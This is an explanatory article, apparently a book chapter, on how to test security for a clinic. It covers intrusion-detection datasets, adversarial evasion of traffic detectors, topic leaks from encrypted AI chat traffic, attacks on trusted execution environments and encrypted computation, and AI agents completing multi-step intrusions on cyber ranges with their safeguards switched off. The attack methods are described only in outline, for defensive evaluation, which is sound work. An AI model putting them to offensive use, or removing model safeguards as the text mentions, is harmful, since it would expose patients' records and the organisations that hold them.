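Testers can replay recorded attacks, launch new ones with standard tools, or have someone who knows the detector adapt an attack to it. Replay is the easiest test for a detector to pass, and much of the published research relies on it.

CICIDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, is one of the most widely used traffic recordings. Over five days, programs imitated ordinary users on a test network while researchers attacked it, mostly with automated tools. The recording contains more than 2.8 million flows, each labelled as benign or as one of 14 kinds of attack. Many detectors have scored above 0.99 on it.

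In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the raw recordings and the code that had processed them. The code ended a flow at the first packet signalling that one side had finished sending, although the other side might still have data to send. The leftover packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset.

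The labels were unreliable too. The dataset's creators had labelled flows by address and time, without checking that an attack took place. For example, the server controlling the infected machines refused about two-thirds of their connections, but the dataset still counted these as botnet traffic. One attack tool was also broken. It was meant to overload a web server by holding connections open, but it signalled the server to close them.

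A model can score well on such data by learning a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but is unrelated to the attack. Engelen and colleagues found that a random forest had learned to recognise failed connections, using the packets that reset a refused connection as a sign of botnet traffic.

They rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the flows and trained the same kind of model again.

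| Traffic | F1 score, original data | F1 score, corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on a website | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page) | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection (slipping commands to a database) | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| All traffic, weighted average | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Ordinary traffic dominates the average, so the average did not change, and anyone who looked only at it would have missed both the errors and the effect of correcting them. The corrected dataset has only 27 examples of cross-site scripting and 12 of SQL injection, so the scores for those attacks mean little.

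Later audits found more errors in CICIDS2017. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) studied how common errors were in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, and *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* describes further flaws in the labels and the packet capture. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) reports that even the repaired software does not end long flows the way standard monitoring equipment does. Researchers still use CICIDS2017, including in a study of a system combining AI and cryptography that relied on a digital twin, a software model of a real system.

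Even with correct labels, a test can overstate a detector's performance if the test data closely resembles the training data. One attack can generate thousands of nearly identical flows, and researchers often shuffle all the flows before setting some aside for testing, which puts flows from the same attack in both the training and test sets. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, reproduced an F1 score of 0.997 on the original CICIDS2017 dataset using this kind of split. When Campos instead held back whole attack campaigns for testing, the best score fell to 0.596. With campaigns held back on a corrected version of the dataset, the best score was 0.949, so errors in the data caused much of that fall. Engelen and colleagues' score of 0.99 for botnet traffic remains hard to interpret because the dataset has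 only one botnet campaign, so nobody can train on one campaign and test on another.

Test data can also leak into training when features are calculated. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues used the frequency of each handshake fingerprint as a feature. When they deliberately calculated the frequencies from all the data, including the test set, the F1 score of the handshake-based detector rose by 0.28, about ten times as much as any real improvement they measured.

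### Fresh attacks and unfamiliar networks

The clinic's testers could make the test stronger by staging new thefts of invented records with current tools and varying the tools' settings. Engelen and colleagues noted that nobody had documented whether the attacks in CICIDS2017 used more than one configuration of each tool. A detector trained on a single configuration may miss attacks that use another.

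Zaro approximated a new attack by removing one family of attacks at a time from the training data. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, all four models caught at least 99.9% of flows from familiar families. For unfamiliar families, the average detection rate fell to 76.2% for a random forest, 40.2% for XGBoost (another method based on decision trees), and 25.8% and 22.8% for two neural networks. The results also varied by chance between training runs. One of the neural networks caught 88.2% of unfamiliar botnet flows in one run and none in the other four.

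The clinic's detector was trained only on the clinic's own traffic, so every attack is new to it. Zaro tested two detectors of this kind, which flag unusual traffic, and they caught on average 10.5% and 4.6% of attack flows. Normal traffic includes many odd but harmless connections, and an attack raises an alarm only if it looks stranger than nearly all of them. Catching one flow in ten may still be enough if an attack produces thousands of varied flows, but the detector has only one chance to catch a thief who copies the records over a single connection.

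Moving a detector to another network usually makes it worse. Atif and Ali used traffic recorded on an Australian and a Canadian test network, converted to the same set of features. XGBoost scored 0.997 and 0.978 when they trained and tested it on the same network. Trained on the Australian network and tested on the Canadian one, it scored 0.81 and falsely flagged 27% of normal flows. In the other direction, it scored 0.07 and caught only about 4% of attacks. Most of the Canadian attacks were floods or password guessing, while the Australian attacks were quieter, so Atif and Ali suggest that the model had learned to associate attacks with high volume, though they did not test this.

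Atif and Ali had already removed several likely shortcuts. Every packet carries a counter whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system. In the Australian recordings, attacks and normal traffic came from different machines, so a model could infer the label from the counter. With only the counter features removed, XGBoost scored 0.05 on the Canadian network. It reached 0.81 after they removed seven more features, while its score on the Australian network stayed at 0.997. Testing only on the Australian network therefore could not have revealed the shortcuts. The 0.81 is probably too high, because they used results from the Canadian network to choose which features to remove.

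Testers can also mistake an ordinary mismatch between training and test data for a shortcut. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) blanked out the network addresses in the test data, and two leading models' scores fell by 11 to 13 percentage points. The models recovered almost all of this when the addresses were also blanked out in the training data. The drop apparently came from the unfamiliar blanks rather than from a need for the addresses.

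Detectors have long performed poorly on networks other than the one they were trained on. In *Improving the Reliability of Network Intrusion Detection Systems through Dataset Integration* (2021), average accuracy fell from 90.5% on the training dataset to 53.3% on others. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), the model that did best on its own dataset fell to 38% accuracy on another, although the two datasets had only seven features in common. A supplier's benchmark score is therefore a very poor guide to how well a detector will work on the clinic's network.

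### Changing a number is not the same as changing traffic

Many researchers simulate adaptive attacks by editing the table of features, which is quick but can produce rows that match no possible connection. For example, a flow that carries 10,000 bytes in ten seconds has a rate of 1,000 bytes per second. Halving the rate without changing the size or duration produces a row that describes impossible traffic.

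Zaro checked eight such relationships and found that 74% to 93% of the altered rows broke at least one, depending on the method and the size of the change. Recalculating the dependent numbers hardly changed the models' detection rates, so the inconsistency had not distorted this result much. Even a consistent row may still not correspond to any real sequence of packets.

The altered traffic must also still have its intended effect. A flood slowed to a normal pace no longer overloads its target. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) therefore allows only two changes to a packet, padding it or delaying it. A sender cannot easily make a packet smaller than its contents, and cannot send it before it has been created.

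Testing a detector on feature tables can also make it look stronger than it is. Some defences mathematically guarantee that small changes to the features won't alter the detector's classification. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) evaded such a defence by inserting a few packets into the traffic itself, which changed the features by more than the guarantee allowed for.

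### Attackers who adapt

The attacker in Liu and colleagues' study knows nothing about the detector's design but can see whether it blocks a connection. The attacker sends harmless probes with the same packet sizes and timing as the planned attack, and any reply shows that the probe got through. One AI model, trained on ordinary internet traffic, supplies realistic sizes and delays. A second model learns from the replies which packets to change, and at most ten changes per flow were enough to evade the detector.

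Wu and colleagues studied censorship, where a user wants blocked traffic to pass as a particular permitted application. The classifier classifies a connection using its first 30 packets. The attacker practises on other classifiers and never queries this one. In the easier version of the test, the attacker knows all 30 packets before changing any, while in the live version the attacker must commit to each change before seeing the next packet. Both versions need cooperating software at each end of the connection, which malware and its controlling server could also provide.

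In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) attacked language models that read a flow's features as text. The attacker trains a separate model on public data, finds changes that fool it, and uses them against the real target without querying that target. Li changed only features that the sender controls directly, such as the number of packets sent.

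| Test | What the attacker knows | What changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Whether each probe gets through | Packets | 96.65% on average against six detectors |
| Wu and colleagues, full view | All 30 packets in advance | Packets | 82.0% and 81.8% on two datasets |
| Wu and colleagues, live | Only the packets so far | Packets | 33.2% and 5.6% on the same datasets |
| Li | Public training data | Numbers in a feature table | 39% to 78%, depending on the dataset |

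These rates measure different things, so they do not show which attack is best. Wu and colleagues' attacker has to imitate one specific application, which is harder than looking harmless. Li's figures include results from changes too large to be realistic. In a check on one dataset, just rounding packet counts and similar features to whole numbers reduced the success of the larger changes by 22% to 26%.

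The live results show how much a test can overstate the danger by giving the attacker information no real attacker would have. Liu and colleagues' assumptions are more plausible, but they would not fit the clinic if its detector raises alarms without blocking anything, because an outsider would then learn nothing from the replies. The attack also needs many probes, which could expose the attacker. Against one detector, it reached only 36% of its final success rate with 200 probes and needed 1,000 to reach 89%.

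Language models can also generate traffic that evades detectors. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey, describes AdvTG, which uses a language model to generate malicious traffic that still functions.

A detector that withstands adaptive attacks may still fail other tests. When Zaro altered familiar attacks by realistic amounts, the four models still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of them, but the neural networks among them missed about three-quarters of unfamiliar attacks. When Atif and Ali moved each attack's features a fifth of the way towards those of average normal traffic, XGBoost's score fell to 0.62 while a small language model's stayed at 0.97. But on the unfamiliar Canadian network, the language model falsely flagged 78% of normal flows. A clinic that ran only the evasion test would have chosen the language model, and its staff would soon have switched it off because of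 the false alarms.

### What defenders can do

Defenders reply that sensible organisations use more than one detector. How much another detector helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues combined models that used flow features with models that used handshakes, and the F1 score rose by only 0.022 over the best single model. The two strongest models almost always misclassified the same flows. When a simulated attacker forged both kinds of features, every model did worse than simply labelling every flow an attack. The simulation assumed that the attacker could imitate normal traffic perfectly, so this result is a worst case.

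A layer that uses different information should help more. Logs on the key server record which program requested which key, even when the network traffic looks ordinary. In the Microsoft case, a log of mailbox access exposed the intruders. The clinic could also route its traffic through a proxy that decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts it. In *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, sensors behind such a proxy could read the agents' commands, database queries and file paths. But the proxy would be a valuable target, since anyone who controlled it could also read everything.

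Retraining on new attacks helps only partly. Wu and colleagues let the classifier and the attacker retrain in turn for four rounds, with the attacker seeing all 30 packets in advance, and 43.5% of evasion attempts still succeeded. Evasion fell substantially when the classifier examined more packets or ignored features that an attacker can easily change. Campos points out that retraining needs freshly labelled attacks, which are expensive to collect, and achieves little if the new data is as narrow as the old.

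Correlating alarms could, in theory, reduce false alarms the most. Suppose the clinic runs two detectors like the one in the base-rate example and investigates only when both flag the same connection. If their mistakes are independent, a million connections produce about 93 real alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half are real. But if the second detector also flags half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms remain and fewer than 2% of all alarms are real. Campos, who tested detectors specialised in single types of attack, says it is still unknown whether combining their alerts reduces false alarms.

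The clinic can answer much of that question for its own network without staging attacks. It can run both detectors on a few weeks of ordinary traffic and count how often both raise a false alarm on the same connection.

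## Testing encryption that protects an AI service

An eavesdropper can study the clinic's encrypted traffic in the same way the clinic's detector does when it looks for thieves. The AI assistant's traffic may reveal the most, because the assistant runs on a supplier's computers.

Suppose a doctor asks the assistant whether a patient with HIV can safely take a new antibiotic. The question is readable on the doctor's screen, but the browser encrypts it with TLS before sending it, so anyone along the route, such as the clinic's internet provider, gets only scrambled packets. A server at the supplier usually decrypts the question to check the doctor's account and pass it on. The model processes the readable text in the memory of another machine, typically one with graphics processors (GPUs). As the model produces its reply, the supplier encrypts each piece and sends it back. The supplier may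 also keep a readable copy of the exchange in its logs.

TLS therefore protects the question only in transit. Protected hardware can hide it from the supplier's staff while the model works on it, and with computing on encrypted data, the supplier never has readable text. Researchers have defeated all three protections without breaking the mathematics of a cipher, by using information or access that the designers had left out of the threat model. A test based on that threat model would have missed the problem.

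### What the size of a reply gives away

Most chatbots stream their replies, sending one or a few tokens at a time. TLS encryption hides the content of each piece but not its length, because it usually adds the same number of bytes to every piece. If it adds 22 bytes, pieces of 3, 5 and 2 bytes become 25, 27 and 24, and an eavesdropper can subtract 22 from each to get the original lengths. In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to recover sentences from these lengths. They reconstructed 27% of replies and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

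In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the topic of an encrypted conversation with an AI model can be detected without reading the words. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 AI models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each reply, they recorded only the sizes of the encrypted pieces and the time between them.

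They then trained three kinds of classifier to identify the money-laundering conversations, keeping 20 of the 100 phrasings for the test. One used decision trees, another was a neural network designed for sequences, and the third was a small language model that processed the sizes and gaps as if they were words. The score summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect classifier gets 100%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The lowest best score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

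Money laundering came up in nearly half of the test conversations, far more often than in real life. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results to a setting with one conversation about money laundering for every 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper would catch 5% to 20% of the money laundering conversations with 100% precision, meaning that no other conversations would be flagged by mistake.

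That 100% precision is very uncertain, because it means the classifier raised no false alarms in the test, and a single one would have changed the result drastically. For four of the models, the projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to catch half of the target conversations. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions would produce that figure, so each test probably used about a fifth of the Quora questions. By the 3/*n* rule, no false alarms in 2,340 questions is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.13%, or about 13 per 10,000 conversations. At that rate, a classifier that caught a fifth of the target conversations would have a precision of only 1.5%.

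Microsoft (2025) also warns that the precision figures are projections limited by the amount and variety of the data. The experiment used single questions on one topic, and most of the answers were similar. But a real eavesdropper could do better than the test, for example by watching the same person for months. In a larger experiment on one model, with 121,111 recorded conversations, the classifiers kept improving with more training data.

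McDonald and Bar Or tried three fixes on versions of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model on which fixes worked less well than on most others.

| Fix | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random padding to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra data |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The reply appears in jumps |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

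The scores are still high, but a small drop can matter a lot when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the classifier scored 93.4% on one service, but its projected precision there was 2.3% when it caught a tenth of the target conversations. Microsoft considers the padding on its Azure service enough to remove the practical risk. OpenAI, Mistral and xAI had also deployed fixes by November 2025, while several other providers declined or never replied.

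Microsoft tested its padding against its own attack. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed the attack in *NetEcho* with existing fixes in mind. They examined seven common ways of setting up an AI application and found full defences in only one. Their attacker uses the same application as an ordinary customer, recording many conversations and the traffic they produce, then finds the recordings most similar to the victim's traffic. Language models use these recordings to write a reply that fits the observed sizes and to guess the question behind it. On medical and legal conversations, this recovered about 70% of the information on average. The attack counted as successful if the reconstruction was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so a successful reconstruction could convey the gist but name the wrong drug.

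The result of such a test depends as much on the setting as on the attack. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small models and tried to tell apart six kinds of request, such as coding and summarising. The size of the request alone was enough to identify its kind 52% of the time, largely because people paste in long texts to summarise. When they removed this shortcut by using only the replies, the classifier was still right 67% of the time, against 17% for guessing. However, the test contained only these six kinds, in equal numbers. A real eavesdropper would encounter many others and would not know how common each was.

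The clinic can measure its own leak with little effort. Its testers can ask the assistant invented questions, some about HIV and some about other conditions, record the encrypted traffic, and train a classifier on it. If the classifier can tell the HIV questions from the others, the clinic can turn off streaming, as Microsoft suggests. An eavesdropper would then learn little more than the total length of the reply and how long it took.

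### Proving what a remote machine runs

TLS cannot hide a user's question from the supplier, because the supplier has to decrypt it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area where a processor runs a program and keeps the program's data secret from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor encrypts everything the program stores in memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines this way. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia has added similar protection to its GPUs because AI companies now do so much of their computing on them.

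Remote attestation also gives the doctor's computer evidence that it is talking to such an environment. When the protected program starts, the processor calculates a hash of the program's code, which serves as a fingerprint. The processor signs the hash with a key that the chip's maker has certified. If the signature is valid and the hash matches that of the expected program, the doctor's computer encrypts the question so that only the protected program can read it.

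These protections all depend on the attestation key staying secret and the memory working as expected. In 2025 and 2026, researchers attacked both with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

The trade publication SecurityWeek reported the first of these attacks, Battering RAM, in October 2025. The attack used a $50 device to feed old encrypted data back to the processor. A related attack, WireTap, read the encrypted data as it passed. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, wrote that the encryption hardware worked as intended, but its designers had assumed that the wires between processor and memory could be trusted. Keysight also noted that the two attacks worked on DDR4 memory and did not directly apply to the newer DDR5, but another team announced an attack on DDR5 six days later.

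*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovers the key Intel's software uses to sign attestations. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way. When the software signs an attestation, it repeatedly looks up entries in a table, and secret numbers determine which ones. The attackers recorded each entry's encrypted form, then watched which entries the software fetched and worked out the key from a single signature. With this key, they could sign a false attestation for any program on any machine. They also presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, which let them run a chatbot's front end without protection while it passed the check.

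De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, instead made the memory silently ignore some of the processor's writes. The old data remains and decrypts correctly, so the processor cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel TDX, they used this to replace the recorded hash of a malicious virtual machine with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed the false hash with its genuine key.

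| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | DDR4 | $50 | Physical access | Read protected data on Intel; false attestation on AMD |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Physical access and a modified operating system | Stolen Intel attestation key |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | One brief visit, then control of the server's software | False attestation on Intel TDX |

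These results refute the argument, often made by companies that relied on trusted execution environments (TEEs), that attacks that watch memory need a well-equipped laboratory. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment would cost around $170,000.

The chipmakers did not dispute that the attacks worked. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

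Whether that exclusion is reasonable depends on why the customer wants a TEE. If the clinic trusts its supplier's data centre but fears that hackers could take over the servers remotely, the exclusion matters little, because those hackers can't insert a circuit board. But companies also sell confidential computing as a way to avoid trusting the data centre's operator, who has physical access to every machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery, and governments that demand access. Chuang and colleagues found several cryptocurrency services that let anyone with a valid attestation join from anywhere, so an attacker could own the machine.

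Software attacks on the same products are harder to rule out of scope, because TEEs are supposed to withstand a compromised operating system. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that can read protected memory or forge attestations without physical access to the machine. AMD issued an entry in the public catalogue of flaws for another software attack, *SKYFALL*. But it does not accept every software leak as a flaw. In its *TDXRay* notice, AMD says that several ways of tracking which parts of memory a protected program uses are known, documented and out of scope.

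A genuine attestation can also mislead, because it shows what program a machine runs but not necessarily which machine is at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from showing the user a legitimate server's attestation while the user's data went to a malicious server. The affected products include Meta's system for running AI features on WhatsApp messages.

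Some services now verify where a machine is, or accept only specific processors they know are in secure buildings. That may be the best available remedy for the physical attacks, because Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory. But customers then have to trust whoever runs the building, which many of them bought a TEE to avoid.

### What outsiders can inspect

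An attestation is useful only if someone has checked the program behind the hash. A supplier could run a program that saves every question and still provide a valid attestation. Apple addresses this in Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It publishes every release of the service's software in a public log. According to an Apple statement quoted on the German site ComputerBase, a user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested software matches a release in that log.

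In October 2024 Apple opened the system to outside researchers. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that run on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can use them to check that the log is consistent, download each release, start it in a virtual machine and send questions to a demonstration model. They can also modify the software to see how it behaves. Apple has published the source code of some important parts, including the code that creates and checks attestations and the code that filters what a server may write to its logs.

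This makes several of Apple's promises testable. A researcher can look for ways a question could end up in a log, or try to make a server accept software that isn't on the public list. Apple pays up to $1 million for an attack that lets an outsider run code of their choice with full privileges, up to $250,000 for remote access to a user's request from outside the protected system, and up to $50,000 for an accidental disclosure caused by a configuration mistake. Apple's list of threats includes attacks through a server's internal interfaces, so it covers at least some of the physical access that Intel and AMD exclude.

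The virtual machine only simulates the chip that guards a server's keys, so researchers cannot use it to find weaknesses in the real chip or its wiring. They also have to rely on attestation to know that the servers in Apple's data centres run the software they inspected. Apple still lets researchers examine far more than most AI services do. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's protected GPUs, calls their security system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and its researchers had to piece together how the system works.

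If the clinic's supplier offers a TEE, the clinic should ask who can inspect the software and whether the supplier pays for reports of flaws. It should also test the traffic again, because streamed replies can leak the topic even when the machine is protected.

### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so users do not have to trust the supplier's hardware with readable data. Many homomorphic schemes rely on the learning with errors problem, as ML-KEM does.

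Suppose the clinic wants a supplier to add two blood-pressure readings, 120 and 130, without seeing them. The clinic's secret key is 7, and arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. To encrypt 120, the clinic multiplies its key by a random number, 431, then adds the reading and a small random error of 1. The result is 3,138, which wraps around to 138, so the clinic sends the supplier the pair (431, 138). For 130, with a random number of 256 and an error of −2, it sends (256, 920).

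The supplier adds the pairs and returns (687, 58). The clinic subtracts 687 × 7 from 58, which gives 249 after wrapping around. The true total is 250, and the difference of one comes from the random errors. CKKS, a scheme researchers often use for AI, allows such small inaccuracies because they rarely change a model's prediction. The supplier knows which calculation it performed and on how many numbers, but not the readings or the total. The main drawback is that computing on encrypted data takes far longer than ordinary computing.

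In 2021 the cryptographers Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that the supplier can work out the key if the clinic then shares the result. The supplier already has the pair (687, 58) and now learns the number 249. Because 249 includes the random error, the supplier knows that 687 times the key equals exactly 58 − 249, which wraps around to 809. The only key that fits is 7. A real key has thousands of unknown entries, but a single encrypted result can give as many exact equations as there are unknowns, which a computer can solve quickly. Li and Micciancio used this method to recover complete keys from several widely used CKKS libraries after ordinary calculations such as averages.

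Li and Micciancio attacked CKKS without solving learning with errors. CKKS still meets the standard definition of security against eavesdroppers, which assumes that the attacker never sees a decrypted result. This assumption is harmless when results are exact, but it overlooks the leak when they contain the error, as they do in CKKS. Li and Micciancio proposed a stricter definition in which the attacker sees some decrypted results, and CKKS in its original form does not meet it. One remedy is to add fresh random noise to a result before sharing it, which makes the result somewhat less accurate.

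The clinic could easily make this mistake if a supplier that predicts illnesses from encrypted records asked for a few decrypted predictions to check their quality. Testers who only try to decrypt the traffic would not find this problem, so they should also list everyone who receives a result and check what each recipient could calculate from it.

Secure aggregation has a similar weakness. In federated learning, several clinics can train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. Each clinic trains the model on its own records and sends only an update, a list of changes to the model's numbers, to a server. An update can reveal records. Secure aggregation therefore adds random masks to the updates that cancel out in the total. Suppose three clinics have updates of 4, 7 and 1. With their masks, they might send 74, −13 and −49. Each number looks random, but they add up to 12, the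 total of the original updates. The server's operator learns this total and nothing else about the updates.

A dishonest operator can make the total reveal one clinic's update. Dario Pasquini, Danilo Francati and Giuseppe Ateniese showed in 2022 that the operator can send a normal model to the target and altered models to everyone else. The altered models produce updates of zero, so the total equals the target's update, however many clinics take part. The masks still work as designed, and a test with an honest server would not reveal the problem. The clinics can prevent this attack by comparing hashes of the models they received before any of them sends an update.

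## Testing whole networks with AI attackers

A thief who wants the clinic's patient records has little reason to attack the encryption. The best established attack on the smallest version of ML-KEM would take about five million billion years on a computer doing a trillion operations a second. The thief can far more easily find an unencrypted copy of the records or steal the access of someone allowed to read them.

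Almost every working network has unencrypted copies of its data. Doctors and AI assistants read records as plain text, and last month's report to an insurer may still be unencrypted in a shared folder. The programs that fetch records also need credentials, such as passwords or tokens, which the key server checks before it releases a key. An intruder who copies a program's credential can get the same key. The thieves who took more than 50,000 secrets from servers around the world in late 2026 were collecting credentials of this kind.

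AI agents suit this work because much of it is patient searching. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers using AI may need only minutes to find a key that had been forgotten for years, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). To learn how likely this is, the clinic needs a test that gives the attacker a goal and lets it choose how to reach it, because testing the cipher, the detector and the assistant separately would not show this.

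### How a cyber range measures an intruder

The attacker in such a test is an agent, made up of a language model and a scaffold. The scaffold is an ordinary program that runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the results and keeps notes during long jobs. The computer usually has standard hacking tools installed. The testers tell the agent what to obtain and which machines it may touch. The agent then works until it succeeds, gives up, or reaches a limit on tokens, time or money.

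The target is often a cyber range. AISI's "The Last Ones", for example, imitates a small company's network, with about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of the network). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the agent starts with access to one part of the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, some of which count as milestones. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI plots the steps completed against the tokens used, so even an unfinished run gives a result.

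AISI built the range because even its hardest single challenges test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines. The benchmarks that developers publish can have the same limitation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. But the benchmark doesn't test whether the model could get from a receptionist's computer to a key server.

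When an attack has many steps, a small increase in an agent's reliability at each step greatly increases the share of runs it completes. An agent that has one chance at each of 32 steps and succeeds 90% of the time will complete about 3% of its runs (0.9^32 ≈ 0.03). At 97% per step, it will complete about 38%. These figures are only a rough guide because real agents can retry a failed step, but they help explain how one model can fail every run on a range and its successor can complete most of them.

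The steps also differ in difficulty, and an average can hide a single obstacle. A model that always stops at step 11 might manage the other 21 if testers let it past that point. AISI cautions that its curves don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. Testers can investigate this by starting some runs just beyond the obstacle, with the access the agent would have gained by then.

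### Putting a key server in the range

For the clinic, the testers would build a range with copies of its key server, encrypted database, assistant and detector, and a few office computers. All the patients would be invented. To trace the agent's route, the testers could store a different patient's record in each place. One might exist only in the encrypted database and another only in an unencrypted report. If the agent produces the first patient's record, it must have obtained a key or used a program that had one, and the testers should be able to tell which from the key server's log. If it produces the second patient's record, it did not need to decrypt the database to get it.

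| Milestone | What the agent has gained |
|---|---|
| Control of the receptionist's computer | Only what receptionists may see |
| A copy of the encrypted database | Nothing readable while the keys are safe |
| An approved program's credential | The ability to request keys |
| A key from the key server | Everything that key can decrypt |
| A readable record that receptionists may not see | The thing the clinic is trying to protect |

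An agent that finds the report can jump from the first milestone to the last. The testers should therefore treat the readable record as the main result and use the other milestones to explain how the agent got it.

Testers can also measure how much the encryption helps by repeating the runs without it. Suppose agents obtain a protected record in 12 of 20 runs with the database's encryption on, and in 13 of 20 with it off. The encryption made almost no difference against this attacker, so the clinic should spend its money on protecting credentials and deleting stray copies of records. If the agents had succeeded in 19 runs without encryption, the encryption would have been preventing a good share of the thefts. Switching the detector off in the same way would show what the AI contributes, if someone acts on its alarms when it is on.

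### The newest range results

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Computing reported in *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. AISI found that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

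Ten runs of each version are too few to show that the newer one was better at this range. If chance alone had divided the nine successes between the two versions, the newer one would have had six or more about 18% of the time. Its three completions of the industrial range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version never finished, also suggest that it was better.

AISI has since built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. The NCSC reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many recommended defensive practices and, unlike The Last Ones, has no weak path planted for models to find.

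| Range | Model | Runs completed | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

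GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold much longer.

The reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule also works when every run succeeds. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. GPT-6 Astra's score covers only the runs that finished, so it would be too high if the excluded runs were ones in which the agent was getting nowhere, rather than ones that crashed for unrelated reasons. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration, which is another reason not to take the perfect scores too literally.

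AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released products. But the clinic's likely attackers may not need those products, because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models of 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. If that gap held, criminals could download a model about as good at these tasks as GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI warned that its estimate cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026.

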